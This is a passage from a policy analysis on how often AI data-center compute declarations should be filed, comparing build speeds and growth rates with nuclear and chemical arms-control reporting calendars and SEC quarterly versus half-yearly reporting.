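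The IAEA can apply stronger pressure by withholding a favorable conclusion. If a state has an Additional Protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activities, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The state benefits because the agency can then make its routine inspections less intensive. A state whose declarations are late or inconsistent may have to wait longer for that conclusion. However, the agency also weighs much other evidence, and as long as the filing record is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether this incentive leads states to file better or earlier declarations.

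## How fast AI data-center capacity changes

A late declaration does more harm when the declared facts change quickly. AI data-center capacity changes in bursts. Developers can spend years securing power and constructing buildings, but operators can start using chips within weeks of their arrival, and a large site can double its computing capacity in three to six months.

Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes as a nonprofit research institute. It tracks large sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. It also distinguishes IT power, what the computing hardware can draw, from total facility power, which includes cooling and other needs.

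### From bare land to running chips

A large build goes through the following stages, though companies often work on several stages at once. The last column gives the type of evidence for each duration.

| Stage | Duration | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Mostly before the published build times begin | None |
| Power connection | About 5 years for a solar, wind or battery project, about 10 for a transmission line | Press report |
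| Building shell | 1 to 2 years for a complete data center, 2 to 3 for a very large one | Outside estimate |
| Electrical and cooling equipment, racks and network | About 150 days from finished roof to first operation | Outside assumption |
| Chip delivery | About 6 months for a large purchase | Outside estimate |
| Installation to first use | 19 days from the first rack to the start of training | Company claim about one site |

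GlobeSt reports that AI data centers on the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant) take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so these times exclude buying the land and getting any earlier permits.

The estimates for buildings and chip purchases come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Epoch AI uses 150 days as a default when it has no better evidence, and postpones the opening date if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It also assumes a chip goes into service about one quarter after its sale, according to its *Methodology*.

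The power figures come from *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, an article reposted on neonvagabond.xyz that also reports a gas-turbine backlog stretching into the early 2030s. Many companies generate electricity on site, so the wait for a grid connection, the slowest stage, no longer decides when their chips can start running. xAI ran its Colossus site on mobile generators because the local grid had too little capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. The largest projects in Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), a count of proposals from the first half of 2026, plan to generate all their power off the grid.

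### Colossus and Colossus 2

Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known example of a fast build. It belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. When the site opened in September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported Musk's claim that the whole project, with 100,000 H100 chips, had taken 122 days. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives the same figure and adds that the company had been told to expect 24 months.

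Nvidia gives the same 122 days, and the 19 days between the first rack and the start of training, according to TechPowerUp. But Nvidia made the chips and helped with the build, so it is not an independent source. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 chips to 2 September 2024, which supports the opening date. Counting back 122 days would put the start of the build in early May, but that date still depends on the companies' own statements.

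The time taken to double the site is less clear. xAI says it needed 92 days to reach 200,000 chips, but its timeline puts that milestone 276 days after groundbreaking. That is 154 days after the first 100,000 chips, if the 122 days for those are counted from groundbreaking. Epoch AI's dates for the two milestones are 168 days apart. xAI may have counted only the days of work on the second phase, but a register of chips would have shown the number doubling in five to six months, not three. xAI's page also describes the cluster as having both 200,000 and 180,000 H100s, a discrepancy the company would have had to resolve in a declaration with a fixed reference date.

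Epoch AI's record for Colossus 2, which begins on 28 February 2025, lists no working capacity as late as 8 September but 280,000 H100-equivalents by 19 October. According to TechSpot, Musk put the count at 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which matches Epoch AI's figure if each GB200 does the work of about two and a half H100s. Capacity had doubled to 560,000 H100-equivalents by 6 April 2026, and in June Epoch AI expected it to reach about 1.1 million on 1 July.

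SpaceX claims in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock-market listing, to have built the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the IT power of Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. The two figures can be reconciled because Epoch AI's leaves out cooling. Epoch AI assumes that, for operators other than the largest cloud companies, a whole facility needs 1.4 times its IT power, which would bring Colossus 2 to about 1.3 gigawatts. SpaceX also describes Colossus 2's data centers as only part of the cluster. An AI compute declaration would therefore have to specify which kind of power and which buildings it covers.

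According to the same filing, SpaceX's AI business had capital expenditures of $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025.

### Abilene, a campus built in phases

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, followed a more conventional schedule. Crusoe is developing it, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, and OpenAI uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, starting with on-site gas generators and adding a grid connection later. Estimates of each building's power from six sources range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147, which makes 1.2 gigawatts about eight buildings.

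The campus had no working capacity at the end of June 2025. It reached 130,000 H100-equivalents in September and then grew about as quickly as the two xAI sites.

| Site | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Capacity after doubling | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 100,000 on 2 September 2024 | 200,000 on 17 February 2025 | 168 |
| Colossus 2 | 280,000 on 19 October 2025 | 560,000 on 6 April 2026 | 169 |
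| Abilene | 130,000 on 26 September 2025 | 250,000 on 24 December 2025 | 89 |
| Abilene | 250,000 on 24 December 2025 | 510,000 on 23 May 2026 | 150 |

The exact number of days is uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its dates to be within three months of the truth for sites that set a size record, and within six months for other sites. Some dates may also reflect when a satellite photographed the site rather than when the chips began running. Still, a campus that takes two years to build can evidently double its capacity as fast as one that opened in four months, because its buildings come into service in groups.

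Capacity may not change between these steps. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene was the same in December, January and March, then doubled by late May. An operator filing quarterly could have correctly reported no change for the first quarter and a doubling for the second.

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Abilene to have about a million H100-equivalents by 1 November. Its November estimate of 824 megawatts of IT power implies about 1.15 gigawatts of total power, using the 1.4 ratio of total to IT power, which suggests that the last buildings opened roughly on time. Crusoe is also building an expansion for Microsoft. Epoch AI lists it as a separate site, but a government could reasonably treat it as an extension of the Abilene site.

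### Slow facts and fast facts

A data center's location and boundaries rarely change, and a grid connection takes years to arrange, so updating these entries once a year would usually be enough.

The power available on site changes faster, because a company can bring in turbines or generators without waiting for the utility. Installed chips can change faster still. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio rose from 92,000 H100-equivalents in mid-October 2025 to 410,000 in mid-January 2026. Operators can also replace chips, resell them or rent them out through the cloud.

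The users of the chips may change fastest of all, since no building or chip has to move. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to give Anthropic, a rival AI developer, access to capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's share was to grow during May and June, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If a declaration is supposed to show which developer controls how much computing capacity, an annual entry for users would be the least reliable one on the form.

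### Growth across the field

Fast growth at individual sites could be exceptional, but total capacity is also growing quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. Newer estimates of the growth rate are at least as high.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
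| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Power needs of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest single site | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest single site | Since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips worldwide | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |

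The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, a summary of the same study, and the fourth from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The worldwide figure comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes an Epoch AI estimate based on company accounts and chip sales.

Growth has therefore kept its pace and may have sped up, though the evidence for a speedup is thin. The 3.3-fold annual growth in the largest site is based on ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within its margins of error, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold, which includes the older rate of 2.5-fold. The worldwide estimate has a narrower range, 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold, but it covers all chips, not just the leading systems. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a figure that was correct when reported would be about half the true capacity seven months later.

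The size of the largest site may also stop increasing for a time. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. That forecast covers only the largest site, and other sites can keep growing in the meantime.

Capacity has grown faster than power in both pairs of estimates, because newer chips do more work per watt. At the largest sites, capacity grew 3.3-fold while power grew 2.3-fold. If an operator matched both trends but declared only megawatts, readers who scaled up last year's capacity in proportion to power would underestimate this year's by about 30 percent.

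### Plans that slip, shrink or grow

If capacity arrives in large steps, regulators would benefit from advance notice of each one. But a forecast can be no more accurate than the developer's plan, and Epoch AI considers future sites more likely to be late than early.

Some plans have changed substantially. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. By November 2026 Epoch AI again ranked it as the largest planned campus, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power expected in 2028. At the Goodnight site in Texas, Crusoe cut its plans from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Yet in June 2026 Epoch AI expected Goodnight to become the world's largest site in October 2027, with 2 million H100-equivalents. A regulator who had lowered its estimate of Goodnight's capacity because of the cut might have greatly underestimated the site.

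Outside forecasts have also changed. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center would have about 5 million H100-equivalents within two years. By June 2026 it expected the largest site anywhere to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Part of that reduction may be due to better methods, which Epoch has refined as it has studied more sites.

In May 2026 Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five gigawatt-scale sites to come online during the year. By early November, with eight weeks of the year left, probably no more than three had reached a gigawatt. The third-largest site, Abilene, had 824 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI assumes that the largest cloud companies' facilities need 1.2 times their IT power once cooling is included, so any of those companies' sites smaller than Abilene would have needed less than 990 megawatts.

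Power is a common cause of delay. The utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data-center connections, partly because data centers can be built much faster than power lines and power plants. But companies find ways around such obstacles. xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, and Epoch AI notes that the company may have installed some of them before it had permits. If it did, a regulator who relied on permits would have learned about those turbines only after they were installed.

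There is some evidence that builds are speeding up. SynMax, a data company with a commercial interest in the subject, reports that the median project came online five months sooner in 2025. Its median excludes extremely delayed and unusually fast projects, which are the most likely to make a declared forecast wrong.

These examples show that large changes of plan are common enough to matter, but they do not establish a rate. Epoch AI's list also omits many of the weakest plans, because it includes a future site only once construction has started and completion looks likely. The share of projects that are delayed or scaled back is presumably higher among all announced projects than among those on the list.

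### Can satellites replace frequent returns?

One objection to frequent updates is that a gigawatt-scale campus takes years to build and is almost impossible to hide, so an annual declaration might be enough.

The objection is right about the building itself, because satellite images show land clearing, finished roofs, rows of backup generators and the electrical substation. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites also need large outdoor cooling units. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting, but sharper ones are available only sporadically. Permits can also list the number of generators, the address and the owner. A government with this evidence would rarely need a quarterly declaration to learn that a new campus existed.

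Images show much less about the chips inside. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment, then infers the type of chip from what the owner has recently been buying. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. For the largest site by power, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, the estimate is 1,037 megawatts, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450. The site's power could nearly double and still be within that range.

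The estimates can also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Fairwater because it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

Experienced trackers can disagree about the same site. Epoch AI found that New Carlisle was the first site to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. A government could not easily settle the disagreement by repeating their work. SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, and Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

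Much of the world's capacity is also outside these large sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the AI computing capacity in service, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. Data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find and together could hold a large share of the rest.

Satellite images would be most useful for timing. Inspectors who see a finished roof with cooling units beside it would know that capacity may soon jump, and they could ask the operator for a chip count when it does. But the images cannot show how many chips are inside or whether the operator has rented half the hall to someone else.

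## How old a declaration may get: working out the interval

Capacity keeps growing while the declared figure stays the same. A designer can use the interval between declarations, the filing lag and the growth rate to calculate how far that figure may fall behind.

### From age to error

Let T be the interval between reference dates and L the filing lag. A declaration's age is L on the day a state files it and rises steadily to T + L just before the next one arrives, so its average age is L + T/2. For CWC reports on past activities, T is 365 days and L is 90, so the average is about 273 days.

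Engineers who study communications networks call this measure the age of information. *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018) describes a sawtooth pattern in which age grows at a constant rate and drops at each delivery to the age of the update delivered.

If a receiver can request a fixed number of updates in a fixed time, equal spacing gives the lowest average age, according to *Age of Information for Updates with Distortion* (2019). Suppose an operator files twice a year. If the reference dates are six months apart, the average age is the filing lag plus 3 months. If the gaps are three and nine months, the average age is the lag plus 3.75 months, and the longest interval rises from six months to nine. For updates that take time to process before they are accurate enough, the same paper finds it best to spend only the minimum time needed. By analogy, a filing lag should allow only for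 the checks officials consider essential.

To turn age into error, suppose that capacity grows by a factor g each year. When a correct figure is a years old,

true capacity = declared capacity × g^a.

An annual growth factor of 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives this rate for the performance of leading systems, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. The slower case uses 2.0, the growth rate of those systems' power needs, and the faster case uses 3.3, Epoch AI's figure for growth in the capacity of the largest single site.

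The last three columns give the ratio of true to declared capacity just before the next return arrives, if every return is on time.

| Schedule | Average age (days) | Greatest age (days) | g = 2.0 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, 90-day lag (CWC) | 273 | 455 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Annual, 105-day lag (BWC) | 288 | 470 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Annual, 135-day lag (Additional Protocol) | 318 | 500 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
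| Quarterly, 60-day lag | 106 | 152 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Monthly, 30-day lag | 45 | 61 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Even at the slowest estimated growth rate, capacity more than doubles before an annual figure is replaced, so the case against relying on annual returns for chip counts doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

Readers could correct an old figure by multiplying it by g^a, but they would have to choose a growth rate. After 500 days, the slow and fast rates give corrected figures that differ by a factor of two. After 61 days, they give 1.12 and 1.22 times the declared figure, so the choice hardly matters.

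### The longest interval for a given error

A designer can also start from the largest acceptable error. If true capacity may exceed the declared figure by a fraction e, then

T + L ≤ 365 × ln(1 + e) / ln g.

For an error of 25 percent and g = 2.5, the limit is 365 × 0.223 / 0.916, or about 89 days.

| True capacity may exceed the declared figure by | g = 2.0 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
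| 10 percent | 50 days | 38 days | 29 days |
| 25 percent | 118 days | 89 days | 68 days |
| 50 percent | 214 days | 162 days | 124 days |
| 100 percent | 365 days | 276 days | 212 days |

At g = 2.5, no quarterly schedule can keep declarations within 25 percent all year, because a quarter can last 92 days, which is too long even with no lag. A monthly schedule can if the lag is no more than eight weeks. At g = 2.0, quarterly returns would also work if operators filed within 25 days.

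The rule has to specify whether the percentage is of the declared figure or the true one. If the declared figure had to be at least 75 percent of the true one, the limit at g = 2.5 would be 115 days instead of 89.

The greatest age is T + L, so cutting a day from the lag reduces it as much as cutting a day from the interval. Under the quarterly schedule with a 60-day lag, a figure can become 152 days old. Halving the lag to 30 days reduces this to 122 days. Keeping the 60-day lag and filing every two months has the same effect, but requires six returns a year instead of four. The shorter lag also gives a lower average age, about 76 days compared with 90, because the average includes the whole lag but only half the interval. However, a shorter lag gives officials less time to find mistakes.

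Shortening the lag is not enough for annual returns, because at g = 2.5 even a figure filed on the reference date would be too low by a factor of 2.5 by the end of the cycle.

These limits assume that states file on time. Among the states that filed late CWC reports for 2024, the median delay was 35 days. At g = 2.5, a 35-day delay multiplies any of the ratios by another 1.09. A monthly figure would then be up to 96 days old, which would take it past the 25 percent limit. To stay within the limit in practice, a designer has to leave room for late filing.

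A regime can sometimes shorten the interval without changing its treaty. States whose formal reports to the IAEA are annual can send information quarterly or monthly through the agency's voluntary reporting scheme (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). The agency still draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year. If analysts reviewed AI declarations about as often, monthly reports would give them a recent figure at each review, but most of the reports would serve only as a record of how capacity had grown.

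### One site on seven calendars

Suppose a company starts building a data center on 2 January 2026 and finishes on 4 May, 122 days later, which is the build time xAI claims for its Colossus site. Suppose also that each calendar applies to data centers and that the government files on the last permitted day.

| Rule | Date of filing | Days from completion |
|---|---|---|
| CWC-style forecast | 1 November 2025 | 184 before |
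| CWC-style amendment | 28 December 2025 | 127 before |
| Monthly return, 30-day lag | 30 June 2026 | 57 after |
| Quarterly return, 60-day lag | 29 August 2026 | 117 after |
| CWC report on the past year | 31 March 2027 | 331 after |
| BWC return | 15 April 2027 | 346 after |
| Additional Protocol update | 15 May 2027 | 376 after |

Under the three annual calendars, the site appears in a report only after operating for about three times as long as it took to build. A forecast or an amendment gives notice before work begins, but the forecast would include the site only if the company had planned it by 1 November. If the company decided in December, the government would have to use an amendment.

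The amendment date depends on what the rule counts as the start of the activity. If the activity starts with construction, the five-day notice falls on 28 December. If it starts when the chips are first used, the notice falls on 29 April, when the building is nearly complete. Either way, the rule would need its own trigger for data centers, because the CWC's list mainly covers planned production.

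Annual returns can also miss a stage of growth. Colossus doubled its chips 168 days after it opened, by Epoch AI's dates. If this site did the same, it would double on 19 October 2026. All three annual returns would list only the larger figure, because they describe the site as of 31 December. Readers would not learn that it had run at half that size for more than five months, which they might need to know to work out later what it had been able to train.

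### Where smooth growth misleads

The growth formula suits a country with many sites, whose openings and expansions are spread over the year, but it describes a single site poorly. Colossus had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so a declaration with that reference date would have been accurate for 48 days, after which the true figure was double the declared one. At g = 2.5, the formula would have predicted an error of 25 percent on the CWC's filing date of 31 March, when the true error was 100 percent. A new site that is not yet on file has a declared figure of zero, which no growth factor can correct.

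Larger totals can also rise in steps. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a country received a large share of one quarter's shipments, its last declaration would go out of date much sooner than the average annual growth rate implies.

The growth rate also depends on who is declaring. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the 25 percent limit falls to 59 days, and even a monthly return with a 30-day lag would slightly exceed it. A schedule based on worldwide growth may therefore be too slow for the companies that regulators most want to follow.

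Some published growth rates are for capacity added, but a formula for declared stocks needs the growth rate of the total. Epoch AI, for example, found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Suppose a country starts with 20 units of capacity and adds 40, 100 and 250 units in three successive years. Its additions grow 2.5-fold each year, while its stock rises from 60 to 160 and then to 410, growing 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold. The stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of the additions, provided the additions keep growing steadily and few chips are retired. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 show a similar gap, with the worldwide stock tripling while new installations grew 2.7-fold.

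A declaration that reports a flow, such as chips delivered, understates the current level by more than one that reports a stock, because an annual total reflects only the average rate over the year. At g = 2.5 and with the CWC's 90-day lag, deliveries just before the next report would be running at about 4.8 times the average rate in the last declared year, while the stock would be 3.1 times the declared figure.

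### The IAEA's timeliness goals

An error limit of 25 percent is arbitrary unless somebody can say what harm a larger error would do. Nuclear safeguards are instead based on how soon inspectors must notice that material is missing to have a chance of responding before it becomes a weapon.

The answer depends on the significant quantity and the conversion time. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive device. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists conversion times and target detection times, which it calls timeliness goals.

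| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that a cheating state already has all the facilities it needs, has tested the process with dummy parts and has built the rest of the device. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The one-month detection goal for metal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that met these assumptions could finish the parts before the month was over. The IAEA asks only that detection times correspond approximately to conversion times.

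The IAEA's detection goals determine how often inspectors visit, not when declarations are due. Reports alone could not meet the strictest goal, one month for plutonium, because a state's report of an inventory change can reach the agency 60 days after the change. The agency makes up for this delay with inspections, seals and cameras. An AI regime with no inspectors would have only declarations and outside evidence, so it would need to receive declarations sooner than the IAEA does to achieve the same detection time.

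The goals also guard against abrupt diversion, the IAEA's term for a state removing a whole significant quantity in a short time. A state could instead take small amounts over many months, which the agency looks for by checking whether a plant's accounts balance over a longer period. Similarly, a company could assemble a cluster all at once or accumulate undeclared chips slowly. More frequent declarations would help mainly with sudden changes. Detecting slow accumulation requires records of where every chip went, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring the chip supply chain.

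Fixed goals have become less central to safeguards. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) explain in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that the IAEA first made its broad aim of timely detection workable by defining it as detecting the diversion of one significant quantity from a facility. Since the early 2000s, the agency has gradually moved to a separate approach for each state. The 2022 edition of its glossary keeps the conversion times but describes detection time as the time available to detect a step on a state's path to a weapon. A state with few nuclear facilities may have many steps left, which gives inspectors more time.

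### What is the matching time for AI?

The closest AI counterpart to conversion time is the time a developer needs to go from permitted holdings to a forbidden result. If that result is a large training run, this is the time it takes to assemble a cluster and then complete the run.

Assembly can take years for a gigawatt-scale site on bare land, but Nvidia says Colossus took only 19 days to go from its first rack to the start of training. Bare land is comparable to natural uranium, and a powered hall with its chips delivered is comparable to plutonium metal, which takes much less time to make into a weapon.

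The data on training runs are better. An Epoch AI researcher, commenting on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that large runs often took up to 90 days, citing Meta's 2024 model Llama 3. Epoch AI estimates from 38 leading language models that training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If 90-day runs lengthened at that rate from 2024, they would take about six months in 2026.

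Training runs probably won't keep getting longer, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of computing 3 times as effective each year, and that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Together these make a dollar of computing 4.05 times as effective after a year. If a model must be finished on a fixed date, a run lasting D years has to start D years earlier, with chips and methods that are less effective by a factor of 4.05^D. Its useful output is therefore proportional to D / 4.05^D, which is greatest when D = 1 / ln 4.05 years, or about 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, runs would reach that length around May 2027.

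A developer planning a forbidden run would not declare the cluster. The interval still matters, because for up to T + L days the developer can excuse the omission by saying that the new hardware will be in the next return. The next table compares that period with the time needed to complete a 90-day run, assuming that returns must also list sites under construction.

| Starting point | Time to a finished run | Does the excuse run out first? |
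|---|---|---|
| Bare land, built in 122 days | 212 days | Yes with quarterly returns (152 days), no with annual ones |
| Powered hall, first rack just installed | 109 days | Yes with monthly returns (61 days), no with quarterly ones |
| Declared cluster, switched to a forbidden run | 90 days | There is nothing to excuse, because the hardware hasn't changed |

The last case is the most important limit on any schedule for hardware declarations. If a company already has the chips and has declared them honestly, even a daily chip count would not reveal a forbidden training run. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, regards dual use as one of the main weaknesses of the arms-control analogy, because sarin has no civilian use but a cluster of AI chips can also train medical models. It favors continuous monitoring of computing as the main safeguard, with on-site inspections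 as a backstop. Under Shavit's proposal, which also addresses this case, the chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model in training for inspectors to examine later.

Run length is also a disputed measure. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that companies use most of their research computing on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A developer starting from nothing would therefore need more time than the final run takes. But the IAEA's conversion times leave out comparable preparation because the IAEA assumes a careful cheater has already done it. By the same reasoning, an AI regime should count only the final run, especially since much of the earlier work could look like ordinary research.

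A more serious problem is that no one has agreed on a significant quantity of computing. Without one, run length has no fixed value, because a developer with more chips can finish the same run sooner. If efficiency stayed constant, a run that took 90 days on 100,000 chips would take 45 days on 200,000. If the largest clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, the 90-day run would take 36 days after one year and about 14 after two. The IAEA published the same conversion times in 2022 as in 2001, but an AI regime that defined its significant quantity as a fixed amount of computing would have to shorten its detection time almost every year.

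The dangerous step may not be a training run. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage compares AI with nuclear breakout time, which is how long a state needs to build a weapon once it has decided to. He thinks some important changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months or more, and concludes that nobody knows yet. Periodic declarations, on any schedule, would be too slow for a change that took hours.

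*AI breakout time*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2026, proposes limiting models and chips so that a violator would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, rather than speeding up detection. It aims for confidence in at least one year, roughly what the 2015 nuclear deal sought for Iran. The essay acknowledges that AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, because better models speed up the development of their successors, and that a large stock of poorly monitored chips already exists. Its figures are based on the author's judgment, not measurements. Even if the limits worked, a one-year breakout time would be too short for annual returns on the CWC's calendar, under which a change can go unreported for 455 days. A two-year breakout time would leave regulators about nine months to respond.

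## Quarterly or half-yearly: evidence from company financial reports

The three arms-control regimes have kept the same filing calendars since they began, so nobody can compare their results before and after a change. Securities law allows that comparison because the United States, Britain and several other countries have changed how often companies must report to investors. Economists have measured some of the effects.

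### The American system

Most American companies with publicly traded securities file three kinds of report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Form 10-K is the annual report. Form 10-Q covers each of the first three quarters and is due 40 days after the quarter ends for larger companies and 45 days for the rest. An independent accountant reviews its figures but does not audit them. Form 8-K reports specified events, such as a default on the company's debt, and is generally due within four business days of the event.

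The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) describes past increases and decreases in the required reporting frequency and proposes another change.

| Year | Change in periodic reports |
|---|---|
| 1935 | Annual report on Form 10-K |
| 1946 | Quarterly sales and revenue figures added for certain companies |
| 1953 | Quarterly figures dropped |
| 1955 | Half-yearly report added, with income figures but no detailed balance sheet |
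| 1970 | Quarterly Form 10-Q replaces the half-yearly report |

Form 8-K dates from 1936. In 1970 it was due ten days after the end of the month in which the event occurred. Under that rule, a company would have until 10 November to report an event of Monday, 5 October 2026, whereas the deadline is now 9 October. An SEC review in 1969 concluded that a regular quarterly report would be more useful than the irregular 8-K. The SEC now argues that the 8-K has become so much faster and broader that some companies could report less often.

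American rules also limit the age of accounts directly. When a company registers new securities for sale, its latest balance sheet must generally be no more than 129 or 134 days old, depending on the type of company. Quarterly reporting lets accounts get about that old before new ones are due. A larger company's 31 March accounts, for example, are 131 days old on 9 August, when its next 10-Q is due.

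### The proposal of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting any company that files Form 10-Q replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, Form 10-S. The new form would require the same information, but for six months instead of three, and would have the same 40- or 45-day deadline. The annual report would cover the second half without showing it separately, although the SEC asked for comments on that point.

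Until a larger company filed its 10-S on 9 August, its latest accounts on file would be those of 31 December, which would be 221 days old by then. The proposal would therefore replace the 129- and 134-day limits with a requirement to use accounts from the latest period for which a report has been filed or is due.

Quarterly reporting would remain the default. A company that wanted to report half-yearly would have to tick a box on its 10-K each year, and could not switch mid-year. This would stop managers from skipping a third-quarter report because the quarter had gone badly, but it would work less well for the first quarter. In an example from the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a company files its 10-K for 2027 in March 2028 and ticks the box for 2028. By then the first quarter is almost over, and the managers probably have a good idea of the results they are choosing not to report.

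The duty to report events would not change, and neither would Regulation FD, which requires a company to publish any important information it gives selectively to investors or analysts. But Form 8-K covers quarterly results only if the company announces them (Adams, Lesmes and Medvinsky, 2026, *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework*). If a company that files half-yearly stopped announcing them, a gradual fall in sales might not trigger any report for months.

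SEC chairman Paul Atkins gave the example of a biotechnology company whose product may take years to win approval. It has to pay auditors and lawyers for a quarterly report that "basically says nothing", he said, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump's sheriff of Wall Street said in his address* (2026). His complaint resembles the case for a no-change return. But even a company with no sales spends money every quarter, and its investors may want to know how much is left.

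The SEC also hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public and that managers will worry less about short-term results. In a survey of 400 executives by Graham and colleagues (2005), 78 percent said they would sacrifice some long-term value to smooth their earnings. But the SEC acknowledges that executive pay and earnings forecasts may contribute more to short-term thinking than the reporting schedule does.

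Professional bodies, including the CFA Institute, warned that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs for financial advisers and their clients (Almazora, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, 2026). A group of Wharton professors argues that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026). Persson also objects that giving companies more options may make reporting less standardized (*The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, 2026).

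The SEC's own economic analysis supports much of this criticism. The SEC writes that managers may have reasons to conceal bad news, and that investors would find it harder to compare companies that report at different intervals. It also notes that a company's figures help investors value other companies, a benefit the company has little reason to consider when it chooses how often to report.

People who prepare financial reports and people who read them tend to disagree about how often companies should report. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey, 75 percent of 183 listed companies favored half-yearly reporting. In a CFA Institute survey the same year, 91 percent of respondents agreed that quarterly reports were important to investors.

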